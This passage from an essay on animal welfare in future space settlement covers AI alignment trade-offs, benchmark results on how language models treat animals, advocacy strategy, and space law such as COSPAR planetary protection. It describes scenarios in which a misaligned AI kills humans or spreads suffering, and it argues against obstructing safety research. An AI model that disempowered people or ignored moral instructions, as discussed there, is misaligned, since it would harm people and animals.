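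Efforts to lower *a* could also lower *p*. Liedholm warns that an AI built to maximise total animal welfare might treat the death of all humans as a minor loss if it helped tiny sea creatures. In the starting example, a one-point cut in *a* would make up for a drop in *p* of up to almost twelve points if only animals counted, but anyone who also cares about people should refuse that trade.

### How moral views change the answer

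For someone who counts only suffering, as Tomasik does, a future with happy animals is no better than an empty one, so B is zero. Alignment then reduces animal suffering only if *a* is below *m*. With the starting numbers, *a* is 5% and *m* is 2%, so raising *p* by a point subtracts 0.03 instead of adding 0.065. Liedholm sees the same asymmetry. An AI indifferent to animals can reduce suffering on Earth only to zero, but it could seed planets or run simulations in vast numbers. Suffering-focused readers still have reason to study *m* before drawing conclusions, because a misaligned AI that fills space with suffering minds would be the worst case on their view.

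Classical utilitarians add up everyone's happiness and suffering, including that of people and digital minds. If the people and digital minds in an aligned future added another 1,000 to its value, raising *p* would be good even if every aligned future spread wildlife. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* questions whether alignment adds that value. A misaligned AI would have preferences too, and they would probably be satisfied whether or not people had done any alignment work. For a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences, alignment might then be neutral apart from its effect on animals, so that effect would again decide whether raising *p* was good. But the essay allows that if alignment makes future minds more likely to be conscious, a utilitarian who cares about experiences would have a clear reason to support it.

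By the earlier calculation, a utilitarian who is only 60% sure that wild lives are bad would cut S from 100 to 20, which raises the threshold from 11% to 40%. Liedholm notes that for someone with no idea either way, finding out would be extremely valuable, as would avoiding a lock-in before anyone had found out.

Rights-based views don't fit the formula well. On these views, farming animals on Mars is wrong because of what the farmers do to each animal, and no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for it. Seeding a planet with life might be wrong, as O'Brien argues, because those who did it couldn't look after the animals. But people who hold rights-based views would also refuse to let people die to prevent others from committing those wrongs, so they can support alignment and oppose farms in space without knowing *a*.

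Some people reject adding up harms across individuals. In *My position statement*, Alistair Stewart says he focuses on suffering, generally opposes such adding, and agrees 50% with the debate statement. If harms can't be summed, a million planets of suffering animals are not a million times worse than one, so S doesn't grow with the size of the settlement. But the bar for a good outcome is higher. Stewart wouldn't call it a success if AGI produced another Omelas, the city in Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's suffering.

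Buhler voted 0%, which looks like the most pessimistic position possible, but he explained that he didn't expect AGI to go either well or badly for animals. He thinks so many considerations could reverse the answer in either direction that weighing them would do no better than chance, so people should choose their priorities without assuming anything about it. The table above gives him some support, since moving S from 10 to 1,000 reverses the value of alignment and nobody can say which figure is closer. His view doesn't undermine the case for safety work for humans' sake, because it is much clearer that being killed by an AI would be bad for the people alive today.

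### Why the model is no argument for sabotage or extinction

For someone convinced that *a* is 15%, raising *p* by a point makes the outcome for animals 0.045 worse in the starting example. This doesn't show that this person should hope safety research fails, or obstruct it, because the model leaves out people. A misaligned AI might kill more than eight billion of them, and almost every moral view, including most of those above, forbids helping to cause that for a speculative benefit.

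The plan would be a poor one even for animals. Lowering *a* by a point would gain 0.77, about 17 times as much as lowering *p* by a point. If obstruction discredited concern for animals and raised *a* by just 0.06 points, the damage would cancel the gain from lowering *p* by a point. That gain exists only if the guesses are right. With *a* at 15%, it disappears once M exceeds 6.5, which corresponds to a 6.5% chance that a misaligned AI causes suffering as bad as S.

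The unilateralist's curse applies here as it does to panspermia, because the people most likely to act are those with the highest estimates of *a*. Hindering alignment would also be very hard to undo. People who kept control of AI could still change their minds about animals, unless they had locked in their values. People who had lost control or died could not. Extinction from another cause wouldn't spare the animals on Earth, and it would leave space open to any alien civilisation that might settle it.

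None of this rules out arguing openly for a pause, as Dickens does, or asking safety researchers to consider animals. Many may be receptive, since the AI safety community includes many people who have done significant work on animal welfare, according to *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* They could include a low *a* in what they mean by a good outcome. Sabotage would turn them into opponents.

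## Changing values, food technology and AI systems before settlement

Anyone who wants people to settle space without spreading animal suffering can work today on AI models, settlement planners, the food that early crews will eat, or research on how wild animals fare. Nobody has shown that any of this would change what settlers do. The evidence is best for AI models, because researchers can already test how they treat animals.

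### What developers tell their models about animals

AI companies write documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. A company that covered the treatment of animals in these documents could make its models more likely to raise animals' interests when someone asks for help planning a farm or an ecosystem. If later models kept this tendency, AI systems might still raise animals' interests when they design settlements.

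According to *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, a 2026 survey of about 80 organisations, Anthropic is the only leading AI company whose core document mentions animal welfare. The survey scores Anthropic 4 out of 10 for alignment with animal welfare, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta 2 each. These scores are rough, since an AI tool assigned most of them. According to the survey, Anthropic has no research programme on animal welfare, and the mention hasn't led to a systematic policy. Still, campaigners can point to it when asking other companies to do the same.

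The survey also describes a dispute about how far AI systems should go to avoid harming animals. Tse, Singer and two co-authors propose "basic alignment", under which AI systems would avoid unnecessary harm to animals when this requires little sacrifice. Coghlan and Parker reply that AI used in farming, conservation or animal research needs stricter standards. In a settlement, basic alignment would count against a fish farm, since soybeans provide the same protein on less land. It would do much less to prevent harm if settlers wanted deer in their forest, because leaving out the deer would deny them what they asked for.

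Developers also need a way to teach AI a rule without distorting it. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* reports that most people working on the problem want to give future AI broad values and leave specific decisions to it. They haven't agreed on the minimum set of values, and current training methods compress and distort what developers try to teach. An AI taught about cruelty might come to dislike slaughterhouses but not the starvation of animals in a forest. In *Which types of AI alignment research are most likely to be good for all sentient beings?*, Dickens expects methods that teach AI a general respect for beings' preferences to help animals more than methods that make it do what its users want right now.

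### Two tests of how models treat animals

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. In one scenario, a user wants an authentic cultural show in Seville and doesn't mention animals. The model searches a list and buys a ticket for a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five options that harm no animals, such as a flamenco show. Across 13 scenarios like this, a model choosing at random would avoid harming animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so 19% of the time.

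The researchers wrote the harmful option to match the request best, so these scores don't prove that the models are indifferent. Telling the models that they worked for a company that tries to do good by people, animals and places raised scores by an average of 48 percentage points, and Opus 4.8 reached 94%.

Scores also depended on the activity. The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They did better on activities whose welfare problems get more public attention, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across the scenarios. Thirteen scenarios is a small sample, but if models learn which harms to avoid from public debate, they will have learned little about harms to wildlife on Mars. The scenarios involve only mammals and birds, whereas current projects for space farms mostly use fish, shrimps and insects.

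Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, tested whether models would use extra fuel to spare an animal. Nine models each drove two tractors in a simple computer game about harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without losing fuel or go around it, usually losing 2 units from a tank of about 200. Hitting a rock lost the model 10 units. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they could apply the game's rules. One version of the instructions said that the score depended partly on the team's morality, without defining morality. Another version didn't mention morality. The table shows how often two of the models drove over an animal in their path.

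| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Morality is part of the score | 3% | 4% |
| The same, plus four lines on how the tractor works | 18% | 39% |
| No mention of morality | at least 84% | at least 84% |

Irrelevant text of the same length as the four driving lines made no difference, so the driving lines seem to have made the models give less weight to morality. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over only 0.4% of the animals when its instructions mentioned morality, and it was also the best harvester, so sparing animals reduced the harvest very little. All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests they were partly protecting the farmer's property. That would be a bad sign for wildlife that nobody owns.

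A system planning a settlement would have thousands of pages of instructions about air, water and soil, and perhaps one line about ethics. On this evidence, that line might have little effect. The game may exaggerate the problem, since a model might run over a goose on a grid that it would spare on a real farm, even though it was instructed to treat the shift as real. The two tests also rank the models' kindness differently. Of the four models that took both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel agent and worst as a tractor driver.

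These tests are useful mainly because companies can repeat them on each new model and see whether a change in training helped. The travel test is already part of a public collection run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Would the concern last until settlement?

The systems that plan settlements may be many generations removed from today's models. Suppose each generation loses the concern for animals with probability *l* if the one before had it, and gains it with probability *g* if the one before didn't. Starting with the concern instead of without it then raises the chance that the *n*th generation has it by

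(1 − l − g)<sup>n</sup>

With invented rates of 10% for *l* and 5% for *g*, the advantage after ten generations is about 20 percentage points. With 1% for each, it is about 82 points. The higher rates could describe companies that rewrite their documents and retrain from scratch every few months, and the lower ones AI systems that train their successors and try to keep the same values. A single early success would therefore matter most if values were about to lock in, because otherwise campaigners would have to keep repeating their requests.

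Even if an AI system's concern for animals lasted, it would matter only where the AI could influence decisions. If its principals asked for a planet with wild herds, the AI could warn them about starving fawns and then build the planet as asked. It would have more influence where the instructions left choices open, for example if someone asked for a pleasant park and let the AI choose the species.

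Jim Buhler's review of whether AI safety benefits every species, published on the EA Forum during its debate week, questions some people's expectation that humans who keep control of AI will eventually help wild animals enough to make up for the farming that continues in the meantime. Buhler argues that people would have to want to intervene in nature, agree on how, and choose methods that don't do more harm than good. He adds that what matters is how many animals they help, regardless of how many exist. An AI takeover would probably end farming, while even a kind civilisation might reach only a small part of nature. An AI trained to care about animals could supply some of the motivation and knowledge, but it couldn't make people who love nature as it is agree to change it.

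Buhler also considers a hedge in which people support AI safety and pay for work on animals to offset any harm. The hedge works only if the animal work helps animals, does little harm to people and is large enough, and he doubts that anyone can calculate the right amount. His objection is a good reason not to claim that the combination is safe for every species. It is a weaker reason not to try the hedge, since one that is too small still does some good if the animal work helps at all.

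### Arguing with planners early

The first intervention on Šimčikas's list is to raise the subject of wildlife beyond Earth directly, and he has little confidence in the others. He suspects that opinions about it are easier to change than opinions about nature on Earth. Many people value Earth's untouched ecosystems, feel no responsibility for suffering they didn't cause, and fear that intervening would make things worse. Helping individual animals can also conflict with environmental goals. These objections need not apply to a lifeless planet, because anyone who brought animals there would be responsible for them, and not bringing them requires no intervention.

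A few papers and talks might lead engineers to consider animal welfare early, and later designs might copy the early ones, but there is little evidence for this yet. The most encouraging sign is that Sivula took animal suffering seriously a year after O'Brien's paper, though the paper may not be the reason. People might instead want forests and herds on Mars because they love them on Earth. The surveys Šimčikas proposes could show which outcome is more likely.

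He also warns advocates about the risk of attacking the ideal of leaving nature alone, as people who want to help wild animals often do on Earth. That ideal makes some people reluctant to contaminate other worlds, so weakening it could make seeding more likely. Advocates may therefore persuade more planners with "leave Mars as it is" than with "nature is full of suffering", even if they believe both.

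The charity strategist who opposes spreading wildlife also suggests finding out which kinds of settlement are least likely to involve animals and supporting those. A colleague worries more about Mars than Venus, because people on Venus would probably live in stations floating in the atmosphere, with little room for animals. That is plausible for the first century or so, but large space habitats could eventually hold far more wildlife than Mars, so preferring stations to planets could be a mistake.

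### Food for the first crews

Few people decide what astronauts eat, so changing the food on early missions would require persuading unusually few people. If agencies chose systems based on plants, fungi and microbes, companies would improve those systems, crews would learn to cook with them, and designers of larger bases could buy them ready-made, so nobody would need to bring animals for breeding.

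One modest step would be to ask space agencies to count the animals a food system kills, along with its mass and power use. No organizer of a space food competition seems to ask for this number, which could reach millions a year even for a small base that farmed crickets. NASA and its partners are still preparing their demonstrator for growing crops on the Moon, so a request made now could influence the design.

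Crops are already cheaper than farmed animals, so campaigners would mainly be trying to keep fish and insect farming out of settlements, which is harder than keeping out cattle. Buhler thinks that fish, shrimp and insect farming could flourish even in a society that cares deeply about animals. A diet without farmed animals might also not last, because later settlers could be rich enough to abandon it.

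Work on Earth could help too. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* suggests that groups now campaigning on diet or farm conditions could switch to building acceptance of cultivated meat. For example, they could try to prevent an EU-wide ban, which could last for decades. However, according to *AI and animal welfare*, funding for alternative proteins is so scarce that even experienced food scientists are losing their jobs.

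The case for focusing on food in space is weaker than the case for working on cultivated meat in general. The same essay on transformative AI proposes laws against factory farms on other planets, but its author isn't very worried about them, because most future people will probably be digital.

### Research on wild-animal welfare

For most wild species, scientists don't know how to measure welfare or whether the animals feel anything, so an AI that cared about animals could still design an ecosystem that was terrible for them. Research could help planners and AI systems predict which animals would have bad lives.

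The charity strategist expects AI to speed up modelling sooner than fieldwork, so computer models of populations can probably wait. Checking which measurements reflect how an animal feels should start now, since the models will need the results. The strategist expects the academic field to take about 20 years to regularly influence wildlife managers. If transformative AI arrives sooner, it might solve some of the problems before the field matures. But the strategist sees only a 5% chance that AI speeds things up so much that building the field would be a mistake, because decision-makers would still need a reason to take the subject seriously.

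Šimčikas sees less urgency because he thinks almost all the research relevant to space can wait until people have better tools and know which worlds and species are involved. He thinks the main benefit of starting now is to make it more likely that somebody does the work later. His argument is strong for research on designing ecosystems but weaker for basic measurements, which would help animals on Earth whatever happens in space.

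Successful research could also do harm. A developer who showed that the deer in a planned forest would be healthy and calm might more easily get approval for the whole forest, including billions of mites that nobody had studied.

### How these efforts could backfire

Šimčikas hesitated to publish his article because warning people about seeding other planets also tells them that it is possible. A campaign might persuade most of its audience and still increase the danger. Suppose ten groups are considering a launch, each with an independent 5% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. If publicity doubled the number of groups and cut each one's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one launch would rise to 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or 46%. With twice as many groups, the campaign would reduce the danger only if it cut each group's chance by about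 half or more.

Terraforming is less exposed to this problem because no small group could do it. For seeding, Šimčikas prefers academic articles and specialist talks. That seems sensible, because scientists in the field have known about the idea since the 1970s, while a popular film could reach wealthy enthusiasts who had never considered it. But a quiet approach can't build the public support that a ban might need, and Šimčikas would feel better about spreading life if a wide debate had come first.

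Campaigns aimed at AI companies carry different risks. The essay on transformative AI warns that advocates could alienate the researchers they need, or make models so pro-animal that the public turns against them, as some people have turned against "woke" AI. A company whose model lectured users about what they eat might remove every mention of animals. Meat producers could also start asking companies to train models in the opposite direction. Today's models already express fairly humane views about animals, so there may be more room to make them worse than better.

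Advocates who ask for the wrong thing could do as much harm as those who fail to persuade anyone. The charity strategist points out that an AI told to care about wild animals might protect their autonomy at the expense of their wellbeing, and could even favour filling planets with free-living animals. Science may overturn today's ideas about what is good for these animals, so the strategist prefers an AI that keeps learning over one with a fixed position.

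### Who is working on this, and what can wait

Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* announces a team that will try to ensure that AI goes well for animals. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, the group behind both tests, also writes artificial training text meant to make models more sympathetic to animals. The EA Forum's *AI x Animals* page lists a fellowship that the organisation Sentient Futures announced in February 2026, and a documentary that the charity Animal Ethics launched a month later.

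The field remains small. One research agenda estimated that at most a dozen people spent any paid time on how transformative AI could harm animals, and nearly all of them did support work such as training and conferences. The survey of organisations found that animal groups were poorly connected to AI companies, though a few organisations, such as the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, work in both fields. The charity strategist found only a few philosophers and people posting online who addressed wildlife in space. Groups that study wild animals are trying to make their subject look normal, so they have reason to avoid discussing Mars.

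| Effort | When it matters most | Evidence that it works | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI documents and training | Before AI systems train their own successors | Instructions change behaviour a lot, but nobody knows whether the effect lasts | Other instructions override it |
| Arguing with planners | Before the first large designs, and before anyone can launch microbes | A few philosophers take the objection seriously | Publicity attracts people who want to seed planets |
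| Animal-free mission food | While agencies are choosing systems | Crops already win on cost | Fish and insects get in, or later settlers change the menu |
| Welfare research | Measurements now, models later | Some progress on fertility control and pest control | It makes wildlife projects easier to approve |

AI systems look like the most tractable of these, mainly because advocates can find out within weeks whether a change worked. *AI and animal welfare* also rates work on models, developers and regulation as more tractable than developing new foods. Dickens estimates that money goes further on animals than on alignment in general, but this assumes that the field has good projects to fund. Lizka and West's doubts suggest that it may not.

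A seeding mission could launch before there is any settlement or any AI capable of planning one. Šimčikas thinks this makes discussing seeding much more urgent, even though he ranks terraforming as the bigger problem. He also proposes a fund to prevent the careless spread of wild animals, and someone to watch for opportunities. Both efforts could stay small until a serious project appeared.

*On the desperate search for high-stakes action-guidance in TAIxAnimals* expresses scepticism about looking for interventions that work in every future, and favours improving the transition to advanced AI a little and being ready to act when events speed up. People who doubt that anyone can influence what happens after that transition can instead work on changes that reach animals within a few years, such as helping shrimp farms adopt more humane slaughter.

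## Space law and planetary protection as a barrier

Planetary protection, the practice of cleaning spacecraft to keep Earth's microbes off other worlds, is based on a 1967 treaty that more than 110 countries have joined. It is the only part of space law that limits the movement of living things between worlds, so it might also keep animals off them. But its rules are meant to protect the search for alien life, which leaves large gaps.

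### What the treaties require

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its citizens and companies do in space, as well as for its own missions (United Nations, 2002). A company may operate there only with its government's authorisation and "continuing supervision". A government is therefore still responsible if one of its companies contaminates a planet.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", but the treaty doesn't define harmful contamination. The article also requires a country to consult others before doing anything that might harmfully interfere with their activities in space, though the country doesn't need their consent.

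The contamination rule is also open to dispute because it mentions only studying and exploring other worlds, while much of the treaty covers both "exploration and use". A settler could claim that raising fish is use and so falls outside the rule. Governments would probably reject this narrow reading, because Article IX also obliges them to conduct all their activities in space with regard for other countries' interests. The treaty never mentions animals, so they have no such protection.

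The Moon Agreement of 1979 is stricter. Article 7 requires countries to prevent "the disruption of the existing balance" of the Moon's environment, by contamination or any other means. Article 1 extends this to every other body in the solar system except Earth. Terraforming Mars would almost certainly breach the agreement, but fewer than 20 countries belong to it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. One reason for its unpopularity is Article 11, which makes the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and requires countries to share the benefits.

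### COSPAR's categories and limits

Article IX sets no numerical limits on contamination. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, provides them in a policy whose current version it approved in November 2025 and published two months later. COSPAR (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary, non-binding standard meant to help countries comply with the treaty. The policy assigns each mission to one of five categories, based on its destination and whether it will land.

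| Category | Missions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter's moon Io and some asteroids | Almost none |
| II | The Moon, Venus, comets and giant planets | Short reports, and for lunar landings a list of certain organic materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and icy worlds | Clean assembly rooms and a low chance of crashing |
| IV | Landers on Mars and icy worlds | Strict limits on microbes |
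| V | Missions that return samples to Earth | Containment, if the samples might hold life |

The limits for Mars apply to the number of bacterial spores, dormant cells that can survive 15 minutes at 80°C. A lander may carry at most 500,000 spores, with no more than 300,000 on its surfaces. The limit falls to 30 if the lander will look for living organisms or enter a "special region", where microbes from Earth could probably multiply. Engineers may apply this stricter limit to only the parts that touch the samples or the region, if they keep those parts clean.

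The main change in 2026 was that COSPAR put missions to all 27 of its listed icy worlds in the strict Category III or IV by default. Icy worlds are round bodies with an outer layer made mostly of water ice. Previously, the default covered only Europa and Enceladus, moons of Jupiter and Saturn. A team can move its mission to Category II by showing a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach somewhere warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. No known organism from Earth can multiply below that temperature.

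The list includes Ceres, the asteroid that could supply material for vast numbers of habitats. Mining on that scale would reach deep into its interior, so operators would have to show that they were very unlikely to bring living microbes anywhere warm enough for them to grow. COSPAR counts the thousand years from the start of this century, so until about the year 3000 its policy could slow the construction of habitats and the spread of any animals inside them, although nobody designed it to do so.

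### Licences and the Artemis Accords

COSPAR can't stop a launch, but governments can refuse to license one. In Britain, the Outer Space Act 1986 allows ministers to make a licence conditional on preventing the contamination of outer space. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reviews their payloads. It can block a payload that would endanger public safety or national security, or conflict with the country's international obligations.

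No American agency clearly supervises what a company does after landing on another world. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise new kinds of space activity quickly. In June 2025 the European Commission had proposed an EU Space Act, which mainly covers collisions, debris, cybersecurity and the industry's environmental footprint. Neither deals with farming or wildlife in space.

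The Artemis Accords are American-led principles for responsible behaviour on the Moon. Eight countries signed them in 2020, and the number of signatories reached 70 in July 2026, according to *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026). The ten core principles include sharing scientific data, preserving heritage and limiting debris, but not planetary protection. They apply only to the civil activities of governments, not to companies. In March 2026 NASA invited all the signatories to an event where it announced plans for a Moon base, so if people farm fish beyond Earth, they might first do so at a base built under these principles.

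### The tardigrades aboard Beresheet

SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, built the lunar lander Beresheet with the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries. A SpaceX rocket launched it from Florida in February 2019. The lander carried an archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that had stored millions of pages on thin nickel discs. Shortly before delivering the archive, the foundation added samples of human DNA and thousands of dormant tardigrades, which can survive for years without water. Some were in resin between the discs and others were on sticky tape.

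Beresheet crashed on 11 April. The public learned about the tardigrades in August, when the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, described them to journalists. He said the foundation hadn't told SpaceIL about them.

Under Article VI, Israel was responsible for SpaceIL, while the United States was responsible for the launch and arguably for the foundation. The FAA licensed the launch, but apparently nobody had told it about the tardigrades either. Both countries had therefore unknowingly authorised a mission that carried animals.

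Regulators would probably have allowed the tardigrades if the foundation had not hidden them. The Moon is in Category II, which doesn't require spacecraft to be free of life, because nothing from Earth can grow on its surface. Earlier that year, China had openly landed fruit fly eggs there.

Neither Israel nor the United States announced any penalty. The tardigrades could not have spread, because they need liquid water to become active again, and they may not have survived the crash. When researchers later fired dormant tardigrades from a gas gun, none survived impacts above about 900 metres a second, and Beresheet was travelling at about 950.

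The rules for most of the Moon then became looser, mainly because companies and space agencies were planning many more landings. In 2020 NASA dropped nearly all its requirements for most of the surface. Space Daily's *The role of the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (2021) reports that COSPAR divided lunar landings into two groups in May 2021. Teams that avoid the poles and the permanently shadowed craters now have to list only certain substances that their spacecraft might release, such as leftover propellant, so a team landing where Beresheet crashed would have no reason to list animals sealed in resin. Near the poles, teams have to list all organic materials weighing more than a kilogram, which would not include even thousands of tardigrades, because together they weigh a few milligrams.

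### What the rules would stop

These rules would not prevent a fish farm in a lunar base. Crewed missions to the Moon also fall into Category II, which has no limit on living things. If the base were near the south pole, where there is ice, COSPAR would expect its operators to list their organic materials. The 26,000 tilapia that might feed 100 settlers would presumably appear on the list as about 2 tonnes of organic matter, excluding water.

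Planetary protection rules would make an insect farm on Mars harder, especially if robots set it up before people arrived. The robots' spacecraft could carry no more than 500,000 spores. At a hypothetical 1,000 spores per gram, half a kilogram of insects and feed would use up the whole allowance. Engineers might stay under the limit by disinfecting the eggs and sterilising the feed, in which case the rule would affect how they started the farm but not how many insects it killed.

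The limits are much harder to apply to missions with crews. Each person carries some 40 trillion bacteria. Most aren't spores, so this number can't be compared directly with the limit for landers, but no crew could be nearly as clean as a robot. COSPAR insists that human missions to Mars should not weaken the goals of planetary protection, though it accepts that crews can't do everything inside closed systems. It sets no numerical limit on the microbes crews carry, and instead wants them to monitor those microbes, send robots ahead to unexplored sites and make one crew member responsible for planetary protection. An insect farm in a sealed module would add to the microbes the crew had to monitor, but COSPAR has no rule against one.

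Open terraforming conflicts with the rules much more directly. The limits are meant to prevent the release of microbes on Mars. Warming the planet would cause problems even if no microbes were released, because it would create new special regions. Warming of 30°C would raise the average temperature from −63°C to −33°C, and many places would be warmer than the −28°C threshold. Where there was also enough water, microbes that arrived on old landers might start to grow.

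Other governments could request consultations under Article IX, since terraforming would disrupt their research. They might also argue that remaking a whole planet amounts to claiming it "by means of use or occupation", which Article II forbids. But they would have no legal power to halt the work.

Mars's protection is also temporary. COSPAR limits contamination while scientists explore a world for signs of life, and it sets this period for Mars at 50 years from each spacecraft's launch. If scientists agreed that Mars had never had life, COSPAR could move it to a lower category, and terraformers would face no rule against spreading microbes, plants or mice there. This is a poor way to prevent animal suffering, because it would lift protection from a lifeless planet, which has no suffering until somebody brings animals.

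Most objections to terraforming would not fill this gap. According to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, the vast majority concern the scientific importance of planetary protection or the value of untouched alien environments. People who value such environments for their own sake would still object after scientists had declared Mars lifeless, but COSPAR's policy does not recognize that value.

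Almost no existing rules were written for a private probe carrying microbes to another star. The Outer Space Treaty has no limit on distance, so the owners would need their government's authorisation, and Article IX would arguably forbid them to contaminate a planet there. The Moon Agreement and COSPAR's categories cover only the solar system. If the probe flew past Mars on its way out, COSPAR would expect its chance of crashing there to be no more than 1% in the first 20 years after launch. A government could therefore cite Article IX to refuse a licence, or the lack of COSPAR guidelines for other star systems to grant one.

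Rotating habitats in open space would face even fewer obstacles. COSPAR assigns categories by destination, and no one would want to search a newly built habitat for native life. Some of the asteroids that could supply rock for building habitats are in Category I. Habitats could eventually hold far more animals than terraformed planets, so even perfect enforcement of planetary protection would leave open what may be the largest route to animal farming and wild-animal suffering in space.

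### Possible reforms

Some people concerned about wild animals have suggested extending planetary protection to other star systems. They could argue for this on scientific grounds, because life seeded from Earth could make it harder for later researchers to tell whether life had begun there independently. If COSPAR applied its 1 in 10,000 limit for icy worlds to these systems, the limit would rule out deliberate seeding. A project with a 1 in 10 chance of establishing life on its target would exceed the limit a thousandfold.

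COSPAR can make changes of this size fairly quickly. It held its first dedicated conference on planetary protection in April 2024 and approved the rules for icy worlds about a year and a half later, though the scientific work had begun before the conference. But those rules exempt missions that are already on their way or in advanced development, and a similar exemption could let an early seeding project go ahead. The protection would also have to last much longer than COSPAR's longest period, which is 1,000 years. A capsule on Mautner's solar sail would take 45,000 years to reach Fomalhaut, so it would have covered about 2% of the distance when that period ended.

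The moratorium on seeding that Soryl and Sandberg propose would not depend on anyone's interest in alien microbes. It could begin as a non-binding resolution of the UN General Assembly, as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit did. The Assembly unanimously called on countries not to put them there in October 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty made this binding four years later. The United States and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to agree then, and few other countries could reach orbit. Seeding frightens people less than nuclear weapons do, but no government seems to be planning it, so governments would give up almost nothing by accepting a moratorium. Agreement would probably be harder once somebody had a mission ready.

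Governments could regulate farms without a new treaty, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already obliges them to authorise and supervise private activities in space. A licence for a base could specify which species it may keep, how much space and backup power the animals need, and how the crew should kill them humanely in an emergency. An easier first step would be to ask every applicant whether its payload contains live animals. SpaceIL would then have had to ask its partners, and the Arch Mission Foundation would have had to disclose what it was sending or lie. In the United States, Congress would probably have to make animal welfare a ground for refusing a licence, and the White House currently wants quicker approvals.

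Existing animal-welfare laws could also apply to settlements. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it and the people aboard, even on another world. Legally, a habitat would be somewhat like a ship, and a country could extend its animal-welfare laws to every habitat it registers.

The effect would depend on what those laws cover. The main American law, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes animals raised for food and all fish and insects. The EU's general directive on farmed animals covers fish but not invertebrates, so neither law would protect crickets on an insect farm. Article VIII also fits wild animals poorly, because a deer born on a terraformed plain is neither a launched object nor a member of its personnel. Companies might register habitats in countries with weak laws, as shipowners do, and a settlement that became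 independent could repeal the laws it had inherited.

### Enforcement, rivalry and speed

No inspection agency enforces these rules. A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice, and an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. Article XII lets countries visit each other's stations on the Moon and other worlds, but visitors who found fish suffering there could not cite any rule against it.

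Supporters of reform can answer that governments could enforce the rules by checking cargo on Earth instead of policing space. Only a few countries can launch heavy cargo, and a farm needs tonnes of water and equipment, so those countries could cover nearly every farm that people tried to set up from Earth by adding animal-welfare conditions to their licences. Microbes are much easier to hide, and an inspector could miss a kilogram of them as easily as officials missed the tardigrades.

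China and Russia are planning their own lunar station with a group of 13 countries, and according to *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, the details of its principles aren't public. Rivalry between this group and the Artemis Accords countries could make each side refuse new limits that the other hasn't accepted. However, neither side would lose much by not bringing farmed animals, and the two still cooperate. Senegal, Serbia and Thailand belong to both groups, and the COSPAR panel that endorsed the 2026 policy included members from the American, Chinese and Russian space programmes.

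The rules are least suited to advanced AI. Licensing works well while everything has to launch from Earth, but a factory on an asteroid could build and launch its own ships. Its home government would still be responsible for it under Article VI, though officials might not know what it was building. Limits on each mission would give less protection if there were thousands of missions. If every mission to an icy world had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating it, a thousand missions would have about a 10% chance of doing so at least once, and ten thousand would have about a 63% chance. COSPAR's thousand-year period for icy worlds assumes slow exploration, but Armstrong and Sandberg's proposed machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years.

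Rules that governments adopt before then might still have some effect. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law, so a system that planned settlements would follow the rules without an inspector. This would protect animals only if the people in charge wanted the system to obey and the law covered animals. A system that followed today's rules would sterilise its drills before landing on Ceres, but it could still fill the habitats it built from the rock with any animals its owners wanted.
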